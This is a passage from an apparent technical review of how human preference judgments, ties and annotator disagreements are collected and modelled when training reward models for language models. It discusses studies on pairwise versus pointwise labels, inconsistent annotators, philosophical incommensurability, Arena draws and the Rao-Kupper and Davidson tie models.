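The annotators' explanations suggest how that could happen. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and wording. People who scored the answers alone checked them against the rules and gave one an average of 4 and the other a 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the lower-scoring one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring in comparison." The average gap between scores also suggests near-indifference, since it was 1.28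 points where the two methods picked opposite winners and 1.58 where they picked the same one. The gamblers who reversed their preferences had not shown this weakening of preference.

In a further trial, annotators saw both answers together but scored each from 1 to 7. The verdicts disagreed with those from separate scoring on 58% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues infer that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. This may be right, but the separate scoring was not repeated, so noise could account for much of the 58%.

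Which reward model looked better also depended on whether people judged by choosing or by rating. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model selected the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the selections against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, the choice-trained model's selections won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's 39.2%, and randomly selected answers 33.9%. When people rated answers, the choice-trained model's win rate was 4.3 percentage points above random selection's, and the rating-trained model's was 5 points above.

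The reversal in the human ratings is only 0.7 points, well within sampling error. The firmer finding is that a six-point advantage under one method disappeared under the other. The order reversed more clearly when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers selected by a different type of reward model. The rating-trained version won by 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% under choices. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model was tested by the judge it had learned from. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, which is closer to rating than to choosing. A developer who both trains and evaluates on choices may therefore overestimate how much users will notice an improvement.

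### When a comparison magnifies small differences

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the two methods on model judges. They told another model to rewrite the losing answer in each pair in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style without changing the content. The rewriting flipped about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared answers directly and about 9% when they scored each answer separately. In another set of pairs, the judges had to assess only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. Separate scores tied on 85–93% of these pairs, but judges who compared the answers directly declared a tie on only 2–7%, even though they had the option.

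Separate scores may be stable partly because they are insensitive, since a judge who gives nearly everything the same score will rarely change a verdict. Tripathi and colleagues have evidence that this isn't the full explanation. They took answers that broke one or more formatting instructions and made them sound more assertive. Separate scores still ranked the correct answers higher, while accuracy in direct comparisons fell sharply. Separate scoring therefore seems safer when the criterion is narrow and checkable. For open-ended questions, tone may be relevant, because a user may reasonably prefer a confident answer.

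The judges were four open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so the percentages don't carry over to people, though the mechanism might. As Lichtenstein and Slovic point out, someone who sees two bets together can compare them attribute by attribute. People can compare two answers the same way, and a small difference in tone may decide the choice when everything else looks equal. Comparisons are useful for detecting fine differences, but the resulting label doesn't show whether the difference mattered.

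### Judgments with no stable preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether people always have a preference to measure. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants seem to have done with prices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences can be worth training on, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. A non-attitude, however, contains no information about the person's values.

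To find inconsistent judgments, they searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

Neither percentage is a reliable measure of self-contradiction. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the person had scored two different replies, which may have deserved different scores. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, not 19.9%. The paper's average gap of 23.7 points fits the higher figure much better, because if four fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average at least 58.

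The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different ratings in four of them. In one of these pairs, one prompt is about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other is about gaining the trust of teenagers. In 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent cases, the ratings differed in the direction the researchers considered correct.

The three remaining pairs are better evidence because each makes the same request in different words. In these pairs, 29% of the gaps exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. Two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted ratings in a consistent direction, and more labels would not remove the difference. Two requests about reverse-engineering an app produced large gaps almost as often, but their averages were 48.2 and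 49.3. That looks more like noise, although the wording may have affected different people in opposite ways.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted into four categories the 44 PRISM cases in which one person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | Cases | Example of one person's scores for one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" |
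| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeats the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for a reply that agrees with a political statement |

The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't indicate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because of how they defined the category. The "Hello" scores could instead reflect comparisons between replies, since PRISM shows people several models' replies to the same opening prompt. A person may score a routine greeting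 low beside a warmer one and high beside a poor one.

### The harm verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency to find that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flip without the less consistent annotators. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm, they divided the variance of the person's ratings on that theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rated prompts on that theme similarly.

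Under this measure, someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 100 counts as highly consistent, while someone who carefully separates requests for help from requests for instructions counts as less consistent. A low ratio is therefore not the same as stable answers. When the researchers compared the two halves of the group, the half with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful by 13.2 points on average. They interpret this difference as a permissive bias in unstable judgments. Part of it may come from the measure itself, because people who rate nearly every prompt on a dangerous theme close to the maximum have little room to vary.

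The researchers simulated panels of five annotators to see the effect on verdicts. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Seventeen flips would equal the headline figure of 18.6% if the simulation covered about 91 prompts. If it covered all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 flips would be 11%, and the headline figure would match the 28 flips from both halves combined. Panels drawn from random halves would also flip some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many. The researchers did not retrain a reward model on the filtered data, and they call the likely effect of doing so an open question.

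### Objections and tests

Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the objection that existing training works well enough because errors average out over many labels. They argue that errors in the same direction do not average out, and the reactor prompts support this, though only on a small scale. They also argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They concede that programs that check answers may make human feedback less central, but expect it to remain important for safety, personalization and evaluation.

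The most serious objection is that richer noise models could account for the problem. A reward model can estimate each annotator's reliability and include terms for items that produce erratic answers. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artifacts need different treatment, and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean toward leniency. A model can also include a term for each annotator's leniency, however, which weakens the second point. Their broader point is stronger because when people answer two questions consistently but differently, as the gamblers did, a statistical model can estimate both answers accurately and still not determine which one to train on.

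They recommend building tests into data collection. Annotators would see some items again later, some in different words and some in reverse order, and researchers would compare answers to items about the same value. Repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. To judge individual annotators, they suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats each, which is rather few, because with 20 repeats an annotator whose true consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

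These tests can't catch someone who consistently misunderstands the task, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative." They can also penalize a sound judgment. If the form requires a winner, an annotator who has read two answers carefully and finds them equally good will choose differently on different days. These inconsistent choices would look like a non-attitude, which Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight, even though the annotator does have an opinion.

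## What a tie or a split vote can mean

An annotator who finds two answers equally good can record that judgment if the form has a tie button. But people also press the button for other reasons, and a group can split evenly even when none of its members is indifferent. Ghafouri and colleagues list three assumptions behind training on preferences: each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling many judgments recovers a true signal. The first fails when a person can't rank the two answers. The second fails when someone who prefers one answer presses the tie button because both are bad. The third fails when two camps firmly disagree, because pooling their votes recovers neither camp's view.

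| State behind the tie or even vote | Example | Follow-up that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared near-indifference | No annotator minds which of two similar questions about running a chatbot asks. | The same annotators judge the pair again, and their choices vary. |
| Strong but opposed preferences | Half the annotators firmly want a question and half firmly want a complete plan. | Several annotators choose and say how strong their preference is. |
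| Options that a person cannot rank | An annotator sees merits in both the question and the plan but can't weigh them. | The annotator compares the question with improved versions of the plan. |
| Two equally correct answers | Both replies correctly name the capital of France. | Someone checks both answers against the facts. |
| Two unacceptable answers | Both replies name the wrong city. | The annotator says whether each answer is acceptable. |

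### Options that a person cannot rank

In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good, but then a slightly better legal career would have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and gives it the following form:

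1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The conclusion relies on a rule about equality. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A without being better than B, so A and B can't be equal. All the comparisons must use the same standard, such as goodness as a career. (A form that only asks which answer is "better" leaves each annotator to pick a standard.)

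Hardly anyone disputes that A+ is better than A, since a $1,000 raise improves a legal career if nothing else changes. Critics dispute the claims about B. One reply is that one career is better or the two are equal, but the chooser can't tell which. Chang answers with a case where such ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original, but not better than the coffee. The person can taste all these differences and is the authority on what tastes better to them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades before the person tastes the tea, so Chang offers two dresses hanging side by side instead. Annotators who compare long answers are closer to the person tasting drinks, because they also have to rely on memory.

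Chang also describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that the committee has evidence for this verdict, and that anyone who calls it an error must explain why careful people make it so regularly. This example is less convincing than the one about drinks, because careful committees can miss things. Ignorance is also the natural explanation when an annotator can't say which of two technical answers is right, and an expert could then settle the matter.

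The other main reply is that "better" is vague. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares an adventurous career with a series of secure ones that differ only in income. The secure career is better at the highest incomes, and the adventurous one is better at the lowest. There may be a zone in between with no determinate answer. If the small-improvement argument is right, it is definitely false that either career is better in this zone.

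Broome argues that such a zone would need sharp edges. For a secure career near the top of the zone, it is false that the adventurous career is better. If it isn't also false that the secure career is better, the secure career has a clear advantage, which Broome holds is enough to make it better. This rules out borderline cases, so a few dollars of income would separate "better" from "not better". Since sharp edges seem implausible, Broome concludes that the zone consists entirely of borderline cases. It is then neither true nor false that A is better than B, and the argument's opening claim is not established.

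According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have offered many counterexamples to Broome's principle about clear advantages. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without relying on that principle. Broome, in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, later offered two arguments for the view but called neither conclusive. Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that A and B are beyond comparison. In her example, Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, who could be improved in tiny steps until he equals Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that any single step could make a comparison with Mozart impossible. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par".

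In *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, Raleigh (2023) objects that the argument persuades only people who already prefer transitivity to completeness, the principle that one of any two options is better or they are equal. Someone could instead keep completeness and give up the transitivity of equality. Ordinary people may do something like this. When Messerli and Reuter tested hard comparisons, a significant majority of participants violated transitivity, and in some of these cases participants did not treat the options as incomparable.

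If the annotator doesn't know enough to choose, a developer may get a winner by asking an expert or allowing more time. If the answers are on a par or the comparison is vague, more judgments of the same pair won't settle it. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. On that definition, reasonable annotators may split over two answers without any of them making a mistake.

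Equal rewards represent such a pair poorly, whichever account is right. As with the corrected typo, a Bradley-Terry reward model would exaggerate how much a small improvement to the plan raises its chance of being preferred to the question. Improving the plan twice, as in the bicycle and pony test, can show whether a tie is of this kind.

### Annotators who firmly disagree

An even vote may also come from people who each have a clear favorite. *Diverging Preferences* examines such disagreement in about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them had recorded ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings counted as a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Some annotators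 strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs to find the causes. One pair could have several.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
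| Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A false statement that some annotators may miss | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements over how to refuse a request were common in MultiPref (20%) and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts, and they agreed only moderately with each other on the full set of causes for a pair (kappa just under 0.6). Pairs on which annotators agree can also differ in length and format.

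An even split between two camps should produce a reward margin near zero, but the researchers' reward models gave larger margins on new pairs. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. The average gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, and it fell to 0.86 only on pairs that most annotators rated as ties. This is probably because reward models rely on features that recur across pairs. If most annotators like longer answers, the model will favor the longer answer even in a pair where annotators disagree because of length.

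Tied pairs also received confident scores. On MultiPref, Skywork, a large public reward model, gave the answer it scored higher an average choice probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called a tie. These averages can't fall below 50%, because they always describe the higher-scoring answer.

### Rewards as distributions

*Diverging Preferences* proposes reward models that predict a spread of opinions about each answer. One version works as follows:

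1. For each answer, the model outputs a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. A large σ means that opinions of the answer vary widely.
2. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a normal distribution,

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

3. During training, the correlation ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that the researchers tuned.
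4. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a strong preference for A. The same cutoffs apply to B on the negative side.
5. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who give that label. Training brings these shares close to the actual ones.

This is Thurstone's general law with a band for ties added. (The next section covers statistical models with such bands.) The spread lets the model distinguish cases that would look the same from a single margin. In the table below, the mean difference is zero in both columns.

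| Label | Standard deviation of the difference 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly preferred | 0.1% | 23% |
| A slightly preferred | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly preferred | 16% | 17% |
| B strongly preferred | 0.1% | 23% |

The narrow distribution describes a group whose members are all nearly indifferent, and the wide one describes a group with strong, opposed preferences. To flag divisive pairs, the researchers subtract a multiple of the two answers' standard deviations from the gap between their means. A lower result should indicate a more divisive pair.

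They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small margin as the sign of divergence.

| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on MultiPref | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
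| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The best distributional model improves on the best Bradley-Terry model by 0.16 on each dataset. On HelpSteer2, that model predicts how many annotators will give an answer each rating, and an answer counts as divisive if it is likely to receive both ones and fives. The model with a mean and a spread detects more disagreement than Bradley-Terry and picks the preferred answer at least as accurately.

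Detection is still weak. If the divisiveness scores of agreed and diverging pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.615 means that a filter that wrongly flags a fifth of the agreed pairs catches only a third of the diverging ones. The spread also doesn't show whether annotators form stable camps or each waver between answers. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices aren't enough to identify the types of annotator in a mixed group, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

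Model judges also have trouble with divisive pairs. A judge using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark associated with Arena, named a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, compared with 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner and 42.6% of agreed ties. The researchers also used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, another benchmark. In six cases, a model responded to an underspecified prompt by asking for clarification, and the benchmark's judge marked the model down in five of them. A chatbot trained to ask about the user's running goals could therefore score lower on such a benchmark, even if many users like the question.

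### Draws on easy questions

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three public sets of votes from Arena, about 160,000 in total, each with 30–40% draws. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that two players are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. Under the Elo formula, a model rated 400 points above its opponent should score 0.91 on average. A draw counts as 0.5, so the stronger model loses points. That penalty makes little sense if the question was to name the capital of France and both models answered correctly.

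Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order and predicted each outcome from the current ratings. They tested four rating systems, first updating the ratings after every vote and then skipping the updates after draws. Skipping these updates raised accuracy by a relative 1–3% or so on average, even though the systems still had to predict draws. With Bradley-Terry ratings of search models, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't improve accuracy, so the gain doesn't come simply from making fewer updates.

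To find out when draws occur, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions, which would raise a draw rate of 35% to 48%, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. How close the competing models' ratings were hardly mattered. Only the tenth of contests with the widest rating gaps had slightly fewer draws, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

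These results concern model ratings, which summarize performance over thousands of prompts. They do not show that the quality of two particular answers has little effect on whether people call a tie. Two closely rated models can give very different answers to one prompt, while a strong and a weak model can both answer "Paris". In the second case, the voter is right to call a draw because the answers are about equally good, but it would be a mistake to infer that the models are equally capable. A reward model scores the answers themselves, so it can reasonably give these two nearly equal scores, and Tang and colleagues' findings are no reason to discard ties from its training data.

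### Two unacceptable answers

Arena visitors can call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on fixed versions of models. They compared votes on the same pair of models over time, so improvements in newer models could not directly affect the results.

| Vote on the same pair of models | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
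|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The changes in ties and in the stronger model's share are too small to distinguish from zero. The ranking was less steady in 2023. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when few people voted and only a few early models were available.

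Chen and colleagues explain a "both are bad" vote with a quality threshold. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below their threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers have qualities of 5 and 2, a voter who requires at least 4 picks the better answer, while one who requires 6 rejects both. The difference between the answers is 3 in each case, so a rejection depends on whether the better answer meets the voter's threshold, not on how close the two answers are.

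People could also have started asking harder questions. The voting data omitted the text of the prompts but included language, length and difficulty labels. Controlling for these left the monthly rise at 1.57 points, and the rise was 1.30 points on easy English prompts. Rejections also increased by 1.90 points a month among voters with at least a month of recorded votes, so newcomers can't account for the whole trend. The researchers identified voters by network address, which may cover several people. Newcomers who arrived later were harsher on their first recorded vote than those who arrived earlier.

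Voters' standards seem to have risen as AI improved, although the data can't distinguish a higher standard from closer reading. Jastrow's confidence dropped when he no longer had a heavy weight fresh in memory, but Arena's voters showed no comparable short-term effect, since seeing a stronger model in the previous contest did not make their next verdict harsher. The votes end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising.

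### Merging ties with rejections

Many forms use one label for both real ties and rejections of both answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, has several versions of its instructions, one of which offers "Tie" for answers that are "equally good or bad", while another mentions only answers that are equally good. Tang and colleagues' draws probably combine the two votes as well, since ties and rejections together made up 35.7% of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues examined before they selected unchanged models. If so, the link between easy questions and real ties may be stronger than the ratio of 1.37 suggests, because voters reject both answers less often on easy questions.

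If ties and rejections of both answers had been merged into one label, that label's share of Arena votes would have risen by about 14 percentage points between January and August 2024. Voters who picked a winner favored the stronger model as often as before, but a developer who read the merged label as "equally good" would have concluded that the same models' answers were becoming harder to tell apart. In the totals, the additional rejections replaced votes for a winner rather than ties, which suggests that many people who rejected both answers could still have said which was better. Merging the labels therefore hides real preferences among apparent ties.

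The loss is greater in training. If a developer records a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones as ties, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns only to bring the two scores in each pair together, not to score the terrible answers low. It may learn that from other pairs if annotators compare a terrible answer with a good one to the same prompt, but in a dataset with one pair per prompt, the tie is the only comparison for that prompt. HelpSteer2 avoids this problem by rating each answer separately, so two fives and two ones are recorded differently even though the difference within each pair is zero.

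Chen and colleagues recommend asking annotators for a forced choice and, separately, whether the answers are acceptable. The forced choice records a slight preference even when both answers are bad. It doesn't show when an annotator is nearly indifferent, so a developer who wants to identify those cases would also need to let annotators mark the choice as a toss-up.

Acceptability labels need a date, because an answer that passed in 2023 might fail a year later. Chen and colleagues estimated this monthly change from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it. Across 18 frequently judged models, the correction cut the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that collects its own labels could make the same correction by mixing a fixed set of old prompts and answers into each month's work. This would help it compare this year's model with last year's, which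 requires a constant standard. A reward model meant to reflect what users want now should instead learn the stricter standard from uncorrected labels.

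## Statistical models that include ties

Developers who let annotators mark ties have to decide how training should handle them. The Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, because its probabilities for A winning and B winning always add up to 1. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the model in 1967 by adding a threshold of perception. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension instead added a rule about how often ties should occur. In a 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues added both extensions to DPO. Leaderboards often simply count a tie as half a win for each side.

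### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Imagine a judge who perceives the difference between two answers with some error. The perceived difference is the true margin d plus random noise that follows the logistic curve. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero, however slightly. Rao and Kupper argued that a judge whose senses are "not sharp enough" can't express a real preference when the difference is small. They therefore added a threshold α. The judge picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and declares a tie if it falls in between. With θ = e^α, the probabilities are

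$$P(A) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

This model is Luce's semiorder with noise added, so a gap just below the threshold sometimes produces a winner and a gap just above it sometimes produces a tie. Two equally good answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half when θ is 3 and two thirds when θ is 5. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

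### Davidson's geometric mean

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of A against B don't depend on what else the judge could choose. Adding a tie option should therefore leave those odds at e^d. Rao and Kupper's model violates the axiom. At a margin of d = 1 with θ = 3, it gives odds of 4.35 instead of 2.72.

Davidson kept the axiom and added one condition, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

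$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Since P(B) equals P(A) times e^(−d) and the three probabilities add up to 1,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(A)$$

Equal answers tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so they tie half the time when ν = 1. (Ameli and colleagues define ν as twice this value.) At ν = 1, the formulas describe a judge who compares the answers twice, favors A each time with probability σ(d/2), and declares a winner only if the two comparisons agree. This gives a simple psychological interpretation to a condition that otherwise looks arbitrary.

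The table sets both models so that equal answers tie half the time.

| Margin | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |

Ties seem to disappear faster under Rao and Kupper's model as the margin grows, but much of this is a difference in units. A margin of 1.14 in their model gives 51% for A, 39% for a tie and 10% for B, which is close to Davidson's figures at a margin of 2. The two models fit real votes about equally well. When Ameli and colleagues fitted both to 1.37 million Arena votes, the average loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson. A developer who switches models can still expect the margins to change size, and may need to change β with them.

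### Counting a tie as half a win

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes Arena's convention, which enters each tie as both a win and a loss and uses weights to set how much it counts. For a reward model, the equivalent loss on a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at a margin of zero. This needs no new parameter and works with ordinary Bradley-Terry software. It can't predict how often people will call a tie, though, and it shrinks the margins.

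Suppose judges follow Rao and Kupper's model with θ at 3, and the true margin is 1. Answer A gets its 47.5% of wins plus half of the 41.5% of ties, or 68.3%. A Bradley-Terry model converts that share into a margin of 0.77. If judges follow Davidson's model with ν at 1, A's share is exactly σ(d/2), so every margin comes out at half its true size. (Leaving the ties out would recover the full margin under Davidson's model and inflate it to 1.47 under Rao and Kupper's.)

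If every margin is halved, halving β cancels the effect. The shrinkage under Rao and Kupper's model is harder to undo because it is uneven. With θ at 3, a very small margin shrinks by a quarter and a margin of 5 by a tenth, so close pairs have less influence relative to clear ones than they should.

Tang and colleagues' tests of four rating systems on Arena votes give weak evidence against scoring a draw as half a win. Elo, Bradley-Terry and Glicko-2 score draws this way, while TrueSkill has a draw threshold much like Rao and Kupper's, but with normal noise. Skipping the updates after draws improved accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. TrueSkill gained the least, as expected if it already handled draws sensibly, but Glicko-2 gained almost as little while using half wins.

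The rule for handling ties makes little practical difference when ranking two closely matched chatbots. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares dropping ties, splitting them, and counting them all against one of the two models. Under each rule, the typical margin was small and a reliable ranking needed thousands of judgments.

### Forced choices by people who have a threshold

Liu and colleagues asked in 2024 what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from data collected without a tie button if people do have a threshold. They assumed that anyone who would have called a tie guesses, picking each answer half the time. On average, half of the would-be ties then go to each side, so the learned margin is the same as under the half-win convention, with the added noise of the guesses. Writing d for the true margin and d̂ for the learned one, their formula is

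$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}$$

If θ is 3 and the true margin is 1, the fraction is (6 + 3.68)/(10 + 2.21), or 0.793. Its logarithm is −0.23, so the model learns a margin of 0.77. The error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.51 when θ is 3. If θ were 5 and the true margin were still 1, the model would learn a margin of 0.58, and the limit on the error would be 0.96.

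Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but it is one only if the margin is meant to measure the underlying difference in quality. A margin of 0.77 correctly predicts that people who are forced to choose pick A 68.3% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of fair guessing. Suppose instead that people forced to choose go by whatever faint difference they perceived, as Thurstone assumed. Then A wins whenever the perceived difference is above zero, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the learned margin is unbiased. At a true margin of 1 with θ at 3, this happens if people pick A in 61.6% of the cases they would have called ties. If they pick A in 67% of those cases, the learned margin is 1.12, slightly too large.

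Peirce and Jastrow's experiment with weights is evidence against fair guessing, because both men were right well over half the time when they felt no leaning. *SAM Audio* (2025) offers a more recent hint, reporting that adding a tie-breaking question to side-by-side scores made listeners agree with each other more. Random guesses would not increase agreement, although a shared bias toward, say, the louder recording could.

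Liu and colleagues also proposed a correction that removes the difference by solving the formula for the true margin during training. If annotators don't guess fairly and the learned margin of 1 was already right, the correction changes it to 1.29.

They tested the correction with DPO on Anthropic's data. A language model with 160 million parameters correctly predicted 53.3% of the held-out labels without the correction and 60.4% with θ at 5. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of about 240 pairs, small enough that the seven-point gap could be chance. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, two model judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. In either test, the offset might also have helped DPO for some reason unrelated to thresholds.

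A further experiment used ties labelled by two language models, which were asked whether the two answers in each pair were equally good. Llama marked 847 of Anthropic's roughly 160,000 pairs as ties (0.5%), and Qwen marked 3,553 (2.2%). Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators had no preference on 20% of the pairs they saw from the same source. Model judges can also call too many ties. In *GenArena* (2026), which covers generated images, a judge with a tie option chose it in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. How often a model calls a tie seems to depend on the model and the wording of the question, so such labels are poor evidence about human thresholds.

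### DPO with ties

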